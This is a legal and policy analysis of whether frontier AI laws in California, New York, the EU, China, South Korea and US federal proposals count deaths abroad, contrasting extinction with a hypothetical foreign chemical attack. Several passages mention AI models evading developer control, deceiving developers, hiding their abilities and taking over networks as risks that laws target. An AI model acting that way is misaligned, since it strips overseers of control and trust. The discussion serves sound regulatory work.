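# Why territorial limits in AI harm definitions matter little for extinction and much for mass-casualty attacks

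## What a harm definition decides and how location can enter it

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, Illinois lawmakers have since approved another, and the European Union's AI Act covers a similar class of models. Each law needs a harm definition, a clause that specifies the kind, size and cause of harm that trigger its duties. The term for the risk of such harm is "catastrophic" risk in California and "systemic" risk in the EU. A definition can also include a territorial limit, a written or implied rule that harm outside the jurisdiction does not count.

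If a country's rule counts only domestic deaths and applies above 50, human extinction would pass the threshold easily because it would kill everyone in the country. But an attacker might use a model's help to release a chemical agent that kills 200 people in one foreign city. The domestic count, which is the number of deaths or injuries excluding those abroad, may then be zero. In that case the rule would not apply, although the toll is four times the threshold.

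The claim to test is that a territorial limit hardly matters for extinction but matters a good deal for a mass-casualty event, a single event that kills or seriously injures tens to thousands of people and leaves most countries untouched. The chemical attack could still count despite such a limit, because some of the 200 might be visitors from the home country, and a law can count its citizens wherever they die. The United States already makes it a crime to kill its nationals abroad, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* notes. But more than 50 of the 200 would have to be citizens for the attack to count. The attack is also a concentrated event, with nearly all its victims in one place. A pandemic that began in the same city would be a dispersed event, and some of its victims would probably be in the home country. Global disempowerment, the lasting loss by people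 everywhere of control over their own affairs, affects the home population as surely as extinction does, but it need not kill anyone, so a rule that counts deaths could miss it.

### The parts of a harm definition

A harm definition has four parts: the kind of harm, its size, its cause and its victims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has all four. In the unofficial text on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the kinds of harm are death, serious injury and property damage. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is the "casualty threshold", or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have caused the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading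 the control of its developer or user. The text describes the victims only as "people".

An event must satisfy every part of the definition. Five separate attacks that kill 20 people each don't meet the size requirement, because no single incident passes the threshold of 50. An attack that used a recipe from a model doesn't meet the causation requirement if the attacker could have found much the same text in a library, because the legislature excluded information that is already public elsewhere. A location requirement also excludes events, but regardless of how bad they were or how much the model contributed.

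These parts vary considerably by jurisdiction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine legal and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, gives casualty thresholds of 50 to 100 for the current American state laws and bills. Under the EU rules, a single death can count as a "serious incident", and so can a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment.

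SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and mitigate "catastrophic risks", and the harm definition determines which risks count. If the definition leaves out a risk, the statute's core duties give developers no legal reason to test for it or reduce it. They may still worry about that risk, and ordinary criminal and liability law still applies.

### Duties before the harm and duties after it

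A preventive duty applies before anything has gone wrong. CSIS found the same four preventive duties in every framework it compared: developers must write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with redactions), assess what their models could do, and take steps to reduce the risk. California also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to describe how they review their assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. They must also publish summaries of the assessments when the model is released. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

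The most common after-the-fact duty is incident reporting. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Paying damages is another after-the-fact duty, though it usually comes from general liability law.

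Location matters little for prevention, because preventive duties depend on forecasts of harm. An engineer who tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent gets the same result whichever city that person plans to attack. If an attack at home is foreseeable, a rule that counts only domestic deaths still requires the test, and the safeguards that follow probably work abroad as well. People abroad then receive spillover protection, which is the benefit of a safeguard built for the home country. The exceptions are risks that exist only abroad, which a purely domestic rule gives the developer no reason to look for. For example, a model might be able to disable a control system that no utility in the home country uses, or a developer might supply a model only to foreign customers.

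After an attack, the location of the deaths is known and no longer has to be forecast. If the victims died abroad, the domestic count is zero, however predictable the attack was. The home regulator may read about the 200 deaths in the newspapers and never receive the developer's account of what its model contributed. Missing that account also hurts the home country, since the next attacker might choose a domestic target.

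Some reporting duties have their own triggers, which makes the harm definition matter less. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control of a frontier model causes any death or bodily injury, with no threshold of 50. But a person who deliberately uses a model to build a weapon has not lost control of it, so whether an attack like the one in the foreign city must be reported would normally depend on the harm definition.

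### Frontier, open-weight and exported models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Legal definitions need a more precise test, and they mostly use the amount of computing power that went into training. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ belongs in its top tier. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a developer can measure training compute, and can estimate it before training begins, so it learns early whether the law will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms can produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

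Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, which help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone in any country can then download, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

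An exported model is one that a company supplies to users or governments abroad, through download, online access or installation on machines there. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which seems to cover all three. Governments sometimes control foreign access directly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable.

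A model's developer, user and victims can be in three different countries. A law may tie its territorial limit to any of these places, so the harm definition alone does not always show the limit.

### Five ways a territorial limit can enter

International law does not require states to put territorial limits in their harm definitions. A state may regulate what its own nationals and residents, including companies, do abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog gives the American ban on bribing foreign officials as an example. A frontier developer's home country could therefore require it to guard against deaths anywhere. When a harm definition excludes foreign deaths, the exclusion comes from domestic law, where it can appear in five places.

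A territorial limit is easiest to spot when the definition states it explicitly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, described dangerous models partly by their risk to "national public health or safety", and "national" points to the home population.

A law's coverage can also impose a territorial limit, even if its harm definition contains no territorial adjective. If a law applies only to models sold or used within its jurisdiction, it doesn't cover a model offered only to foreign customers, however broad the harm definition. According to the summary in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, an existing Californian duty to document training data concerns AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use".

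A court may read a territorial limit into a statute that doesn't mention one. Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* sets out the rule that American judges presume federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If a judge finds no clear sign of wider reach, the judge asks what the provision focuses on and whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The Supreme Court settled this test by five votes to four in *Abitron* (2023). The choice of focus could matter a good deal for an AI law, because a developer's failure to test a model happens at its own offices, whereas a poisoning happens where the victims are. A statute's reach can also differ between crimes and private lawsuits. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court allowed the federal racketeering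 statute to cover some crimes committed abroad but required private plaintiffs to prove an injury in the United States. State laws such as SB 53 are a separate question, because some states have adopted a presumption of their own and others have rejected one.

Location can also enter through an agency's mandate. Legislatures often write a general definition and leave the detail to a regulator, whose job is to protect its own public. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) directs federal agencies to regulate only where the law requires it, where the law needs interpreting, or where there is a compelling public need, such as the failure of markets to protect "the well-being of the American people". An agency with that instruction could easily read a neutral word like "public" to mean only Americans. This is still hypothetical for frontier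 AI at the federal level, since CSIS found no federal framework in place by June 2026.

The last is the weight that federal agencies give to foreign lives when they compare a rule's costs with its benefits under a document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version, as Hay and Xie (2023) describe it, directs agencies to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. The Biden administration's 2023 draft widened the analysis to include effects on noncitizens living abroad. President Trump then ordered the 2003 version reinstated in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). A safeguard whose benefits fall mostly abroad can look unjustified on the domestic figures, even if the statute behind it covers deaths everywhere.

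Officials can still consider foreign effects that are reported as a separate figure, but practice seems to have been stricter than the guidance. Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, describes how agencies traditionally left foreign impacts out of regulatory analysis entirely, then broke with that tradition when they began to count the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide. They did so with almost no legal analysis of whether their statutes allowed it, and Rowell warned that this left the resulting rules open to challenge in court. An AI regulator that counted deaths abroad could face the same challenge unless the legislature had clearly authorized it to count them.

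## Reading a law to find out whose harms it counts

A reader can usually find out whether a law counts deaths abroad from a few of its clauses, in four steps.

1. Find the harm definition. It normally sits among the definitions near the start, under a label such as "catastrophic risk" or "systemic risk".
2. Look for place words, such as "national", "domestic" or "Union", and check what each one qualifies. "National" in front of "public health" restricts which victims count. "National" in front of "standards" does not.
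3. Check which models and developers the law covers. A broad harm definition is no help if the model that caused the deaths is outside the law.
4. If no place word limits the harm, ask how a court or regulator would probably treat the omission.

The law's exact wording matters because summaries drop words. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, gives the casualty threshold as "50+ deaths or serious injuries". The bill requires more than 50, so an attack with exactly 50 victims would meet the summary's threshold but not the bill's. Omitting the word "national" from a summary would mislead readers far more.

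### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The casualty threshold is "more than 50 people", with no mention of where they live or die, so its plain wording covers the 200 victims of the chemical attack in a foreign city.

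The act does name places elsewhere. The full text on AGORA opens with findings about the benefits of AI for "Californians and the California economy", and a later clause lets developers redact documents to protect "the national security of the United States". California's legislators also wrote "Californians" into their separate law on training data. Courts often infer from a contrast like this that leaving out a place was deliberate, though the inference is weaker if the drafters weren't thinking about foreign victims, which seems quite likely. The findings also refer to "public safety" and "protection of the public", and someone arguing for a narrow reading could claim that this means California's public. But findings explain why a legislature acted, and they rarely override a plain word like "people" in the operative clause.

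One part of the definition could make location matter indirectly. A model can meet the causation requirement by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be "the crime of murder" if a human had done it. A lawyer could ask whose murder law applies, since California generally punishes only crimes committed at least partly in the state, and a killing in another country might not be a Californian crime. The better reading is that these words describe a kind of conduct, whether or not California could prosecute it. The federal murder statute makes a similar separation, defining murder as an unlawful killing with malice in one subsection and covering where the killing must occur in another. The question doesn't arise for the chemical attack, because expert-level help with a chemical weapon meets the causation requirement on its own.

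The act also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion depends on who acts, but it probably leaves out more deaths abroad than at home, because the federal government does most of its lawful killing in military operations overseas. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 60 people in another country, the definition would not cover those deaths.

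SB 53's coverage doesn't add an explicit territorial limit either. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold, and the definition doesn't require that person to offer the model to Californians. California would still need some connection to a developer to enforce the law, but that is easy to show for companies headquartered in the state. A model exported by such a company appears to be covered even if no Californian ever uses it.

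In *Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court allowed investors outside California to sue under a state securities law over market manipulation carried out in California. The law regulated conduct in the state, and the court saw no reason to protect only the investors who had bought their shares there. Securities fraud is very different from chemical weapons, and the case concerned private lawsuits, but it suggests that a developer in San Francisco could not easily escape SB 53 by pointing out that the foreseeable victims were all abroad.

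New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought the definition close to California's, with a threshold of more than 50 people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the act as requiring large developers to explain in detail how they evaluate whether their models could pose a "catastrophic risk" from misuse or loss of control. The act takes effect in January 2027.

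The 2025 version also had a scope clause, which shows why coverage needs a separate check. It applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Almost any model available online would be covered, because some New Yorkers would use it. But a model built in California and supplied only to a foreign government would fall outside the clause, even though the harm definition covered victims everywhere.

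Illinois has now joined California and New York, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank that lists the state's SB 315 as enacted. CSIS names SB 315 among the state measures that share core priorities with international approaches, and Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as "closely related". The best guess is therefore that the Illinois law should be read like California's, although one phrase in a scope clause could change the result.

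### The federal proposals

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create federal duties for the same class of developers. Its harm definition repeats California's numbers for casualties and property damage, and also requires a single incident. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of causes. California's law requires "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the bill requires help that is "not publicly available". The bill also has a separate test of acceptable risk that weighs a model's benefits against its dangers. Its harm definition doesn't mention Americans, the United States or any other place.

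The bill repeatedly uses a phrase that sounds geographical. A foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", a developer must operate in such commerce, and to "deploy" a model is to make it available there. The phrase describes models and companies, not victims. Drafters use it mainly to show that a bill stays within Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states.

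In practice the phrase gives the bill wide coverage. An American company that sells a model only to customers in Indonesia is engaged in foreign commerce, so the model is covered. A model that a Chinese company sells to Americans is covered for the same reason. The bill probably doesn't cover a model that a foreign company builds and sells only in other foreign countries, because federal statutes normally use "foreign commerce" to mean commerce between the United States and somewhere else.

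Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted a competing bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's October 2026 account of it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension. The reported threshold has no wording about where the harm must occur. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft, so the wording may well change.

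The draft's list of causes matters more for the chemical attack than location does. As reported, the list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control, but not chemical weapons. The power to block a model would therefore not apply to one that helped an attacker poison 200 people, even in Chicago.

The Senate's several proposals offer less wording to interpret. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. In October, Maria Cantwell published a framework that would have a federal standards institute write rules for systems capable of "catastrophic harm". According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the harms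 include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of human control, again with no location specified. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for incidents that "could threaten either country or international security", so the framework takes at least some account of harm outside the United States. But it is an outline, so a court would have no statutory definition to apply. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have gone further by introducing a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

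Two other proposals show that whether a bill's definition names a country may not settle whose harms count. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence". A summary of their bill, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), defines it partly as AI able to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The word "including" introduces an example, so a system that could overthrow only some other government might still qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Even if the definition of those incidents is neutral about location, the department's mission is to protect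 the American homeland, and an official there might hesitate to shut down an American company's model over deaths in another country.

### When the law does not mention a place

The harm definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the main American texts, don't mention any place. Any territorial limit would have to come from how courts interpret the definitions or how officials and companies apply them.

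The most obvious argument for reading a federal law to count only domestic harms is the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The FRONTIER Act's references to foreign commerce probably wouldn't rebut it, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce did not extend a securities statute to transactions abroad. A clause that counted deaths "anywhere in the world" would be much stronger evidence, and so would a provision that makes sense only if it applies abroad, such as one that makes it a crime to kill an American outside the United States. But the presumption may have little effect on the bill's preventive duties. An American developer writes its safety framework and tests its models mostly at home,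 so requiring it to consider victims abroad is arguably a domestic application of the law. The developer would have a stronger argument against a duty that arises only after harm has occurred, because the event that triggers the duty may then be entirely foreign.

Statements by a bill's sponsors could also influence a court. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, the lead sponsor promises that the FRONTIER Act "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk". A lawyer could cite this as weak evidence that Congress had American victims in mind. Legislators nearly always describe how a bill will help their own voters, and a law that counts harms to everyone would also protect Americans. Many judges also give such statements little or no weight when the text is clear.

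How the law is applied is harder to predict and might matter more. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The official could not change the figure of 50, because the bill allows changes only to the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. But the requirements could focus developers' safety work on attacks against American cities and infrastructure, and companies would then have little legal reason to spend money studying anything else. This limit would not appear in the harm definition, and it might be difficult to challenge, because the agency would only be choosing which risks to put first.

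California has left less of this to officials. Under SB 53, each large developer must set its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". Any territorial limit that developed in California would probably start in the companies' own frameworks, for instance if a company modelled attacks only on American targets and no official objected.

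### The European Union's reference to its own market

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act is harder to interpret than the American texts because, unlike them, it mentions a place. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". An alternative follows, which also begins with "due to". It covers harm that has already happened, or that a developer could reasonably foresee, to people's health and safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, roughly the series of businesses that build on a model and pass it on.

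The definition can be read in two ways, depending on how much of it the words "Union market" govern. On one reading, a risk must always have a significant impact on the Union market, whether through the model's reach or through its harmful effects. A model that could help kill 200 people abroad would then qualify only if those deaths also disturbed the European market. On the other reading, a serious effect on public health or safety is enough by itself, so the same model might pose a systemic risk whatever happens to the market.

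The grammar favours the first reading. "Due to" appears twice, and both times it seems to explain the impact on the market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) summarizes the definition consistently with this reading, as a combination of high-impact capabilities, "market-wide effects" and propagation across the value chain. The paper also explains that "systemic risk" came into EU law from financial regulation, where a 2010 regulation defined it as a risk of disruption to the financial system with potentially serious consequences for "the internal market and the real economy". In this tradition, a systemic risk is a risk to a particular system, and the EU's legislators had already limited that system to their own market.

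The case for the second reading rests on the law's purpose. Article 1 commits the act to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It would be odd if a model that endangered thousands of lives counted only because those deaths would affect trade. But this argument doesn't show that harm to foreign victims counts. The same article refers to protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union", and "in the Union" could describe either the systems or the effects. A court could accept public health as a separate ground and still decide that it means public health in Europe.

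The first reading can still cover some deaths abroad. An attack on a foreign port that halted European supply chains could have a significant impact on the Union market even if it killed no Europeans. The chemical attack is harder to include, because 200 deaths in a distant city would normally have little effect on that market. The wording therefore seems to exclude such deaths more often than not, although no court has settled the question.

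Another limit is that the act covers general-purpose models only if they are placed on the Union market, wherever the developer is based. An American model that Europeans can buy is covered, but a model that a French company supplied only to customers outside Europe might not be.

The act's territorial limit may affect developers less in practice than its wording suggests. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document companies can use to show they comply with the act. Zhang and colleagues list the four kinds of risk it gives special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these depends on where the victims are. A developer following the code therefore has little reason to consider where an attack would happen when it tests whether its model can help with chemical weapons.

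### Laws that start from the domestic market

China's generative AI rules have a much clearer boundary, set almost entirely by which services they cover. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the domestic public. A Chinese company that served only foreign customers would therefore fall outside the measures, however dangerous its model was.

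Even for services inside China, the measures have no casualty threshold that foreign deaths could meet. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, they must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security and do little to prevent catastrophes. A separate framework, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control but is not binding. The foreign chemical attack therefore falls outside the binding measures because they have no casualty threshold and, if the model was offered only abroad, also because they don't cover services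 outside China.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also refers to the domestic market, but with nearly the opposite effect. Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it covers foreign companies that the law would otherwise not reach. It doesn't exempt anything a Korean company does at home, because a country's laws ordinarily apply to conduct on its own territory without a special clause. The reference to the domestic market therefore doesn't mean that the act ignores foreign victims.

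The Korean act's safety duty covers AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The duty doesn't specify a minimum number of casualties or where the harm must occur. A Korean developer could reasonably take it to include risks to people abroad, but a regulator could just as reasonably concentrate on Korean users, whom the act mentions repeatedly. The regulator has more discretion than under California's law, because the Korean act has no definition of catastrophe against which to check that choice.

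The table below compares the eight texts. Its last column gives a judgement about the most likely reading of the harm definition and coverage only. It is not a prediction of what an agency would do.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | Place words | Models covered | Deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None in the harm definition | Above 10²⁶ operations | Count |
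| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Close to California's, as amended | None in the harm definition | Frontier models with a link to New York (2025 version) | Probably count |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Probably close to California's | Probably none | Frontier models | Probably count |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None in the harm definition | Above 10²⁶ operations, in interstate or foreign commerce | Probably count, but a court could disagree |
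| AEGIS Act (private draft) | More than 50 people or $1 billion, and imminent | None reported | The largest developers' models | Probably count, except from chemical weapons |
| EU AI Act (in force) | No number | "Union market" | General-purpose models on the EU market, presumed systemic above 10²⁵ operations | Count if the EU market suffers; otherwise doubtful |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | No number | The public in mainland China | Services offered to that public | Do not count |
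| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | No number | Domestic market or users, for conduct abroad | Systems trained with very large amounts of computing power | Not excluded, but left to the regulator |

The federal entries are the most likely to change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor. If the act has not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

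The rewrite also affects which harm definition would apply. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on frontier developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. If a court then read the federal definition as covering only harm within the United States, California's broader definition might no longer be available to cover harm abroad. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. A state law that counted deaths abroad would have a good claim to be more protective, unless a court considered only how well each law protected Americans.

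## Testing the definition against extinction and global disempowerment

The argument that a territorial limit cannot exclude extinction has three steps.

1. Human extinction kills everyone in every jurisdiction.
2. If a jurisdiction has more people than its casualty threshold, extinction kills enough people there to pass it.
3. A rule that ignores deaths elsewhere therefore still records enough deaths at home.

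The margin is very large. California has about 39.5 million people, roughly 790,000 times a threshold of 50. A country with about 390,000 people, similar to Iceland's population, has 7,800 times the threshold. The argument fails only for a place as small as Pitcairn, a British territory in the Pacific with about 50 residents, and nobody trains frontier models there.

A global catastrophe could meet a domestic death threshold even if most people survived. California's count would pass 50 if about 1.3 in every million residents died, so a catastrophe that reached the state at all would probably be enough. Extinction would also meet a threshold that counts only citizens, and it would meet the EU's requirement of a significant impact on the Union market because the market would no longer exist.

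The argument applies only to limits on which victims count. A territorial limit on which models a law covers can still exclude a model that could cause extinction. If a French company's model falls outside the EU AI Act because only customers outside Europe can use it, the company has no duties under the act for that model, even if it could kill everyone in Europe.

Besides passing the casualty threshold, an event must involve a kind of harm and a cause that the definition covers, and someone has to recognize the risk in time. If a law misses an event and would still miss it with deaths everywhere counted, the territorial limit is not the problem.

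### Extinction without a qualifying incident

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, counts deaths only if they arise from "a single incident" with one of the listed causes. Extinction through an engineered pandemic would probably qualify, because the release of the pathogen is one incident even if the deaths occur over years.

A slower process might not fit the definition. Suppose that AI systems come to run farms, power grids and hospitals, that competition pushes their operators to cut safety margins, and that people die over several decades in many separate failures. In theory, 790,000 failures that each killed 50 Californians would kill the state's entire population without any single incident exceeding the 50-death threshold. In practice, at least one failure would almost certainly kill more than 50 people. The definition would then cover that failure, but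 a developer could assess the risk of a hospital blackout without considering the process that was causing all the failures.

The bill also shares California's exclusion for lawful federal activity. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in nuclear command and the model's advice contributed to a nuclear war, the exclusion could apply no matter how many people died. Counting foreign deaths would not change this result, which depends on who used the model, or the earlier one, which depends on the number of incidents.

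### Disempowerment without deaths

Researchers and legislators use the word "catastrophic" very differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, applies it to recoverable events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 820 million people. California's law applies it to events that cause more than 50 deaths. The chapter puts extinction in a separate "existential" category, along with permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Almost any event it calls catastrophic would pass a statutory casualty threshold if it killed even a tiny share of the people affected. An existential event might not, because people can lose control of their future without dying.

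Whether the law covers a loss of control depends heavily on how it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It also lists loss of autonomy as a separate harm, alongside physical, emotional, financial and environmental harm.

A sudden loss of control would probably fall within the American definitions. A model that escaped its developer and took over banks or communications networks would be evading control, and it could easily cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is broader because the bill treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires a death or injury. Under the bill, developers must also report the theft of a model's weights, and a model's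 deception of its developer if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They have 72 hours to report once they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any model rebelling or seizing power, is much harder to fit into these laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may listen more to those companies and less to voters, and then write rules that speed up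 the replacement of workers.

Very little in this process would meet the American definitions. Each model may do exactly what its owner wants, so no developer loses control. People may keep their homes and savings, and falling wages are not ordinarily damage to property. The FRONTIER Act's definition of property also excludes losses in share value. There may be no single incident and no deaths, in which case a worldwide count would also be zero.

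The EU's definition suits gradual disempowerment better. It has no casualty threshold, and its references to fundamental rights and "society as a whole" seem to cover a lasting loss of political control by Europeans, which would surely also affect the Union market. But it would be hard to link the loss to particular models, since the process results from separate decisions by thousands of companies and governments. The argument that gradual disempowerment will happen is also still theoretical, and voters might stop the process while they still could.

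### Proving the risk in time

Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a law would be useless, because a rule defined by its outcome cannot apply until the outcome has occurred, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". The post recommends prohibiting the steps that come before the disaster. Its model is nuclear agreements, which use measurable amounts of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Comparable warning signs for AI might include the ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though the post offers these only as illustrations.

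Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because they define a catastrophic *risk*, so their preventive duties apply before the catastrophe happens. Their after-the-fact duties would have no value after extinction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to report an incident could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, but no one would be left to collect the penalty. The threat of damages would not deter much either, since a company would not expect to be sued after extinction.

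The preventive duties still require someone to show that the risk exists. The FRONTIER Act covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and defines neither word. There is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a probability, so the available figures are judgements. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AGI over the next century. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley describe the AI figures as more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

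These estimates cover all AI development, but a developer has to assess its own model. If it puts that model's contribution at one in a million, it could argue that the risk is not material and leave extinction out of its tests. A regulator could answer that even a tiny chance of killing everyone is material. The regulator's argument seems better, but the bill's definition does not clearly support either. Counting harm worldwide would not settle this, because the dispute is about probability.

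The bill lets the government act before anyone has died. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (one that is present or impending). The Secretary would first have to set out the factual basis in writing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the bill's system of independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Earlier fixes would be especially valuable against a model that could hide its abilities, since evidence of an imminent disaster might arrive too late to use.

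Lori Trahan's changes to the bill could help. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Officials could observe this step well before any deaths. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that the full text was not yet public.

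### A catastrophe that spares the home country

A territorial limit can exclude one kind of global catastrophe from the definition. Suppose a disaster kills 5 billion people but nobody in a remote country with its own frontier AI law. If that law counts only domestic deaths, the count is zero. Counting foreign deaths would be enough to bring the disaster within the definition, so the territorial limit causes the exclusion.

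A realistic example is hard to construct. A country cut off from world trade would probably lose more than 50 people just from a lack of imported medicine, although a court might not accept that the model had materially contributed to those deaths. A developer would also have to know in advance that its own country would escape. Hardly anyone could predict with confidence that a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill billions abroad and no more than 50 people at home.

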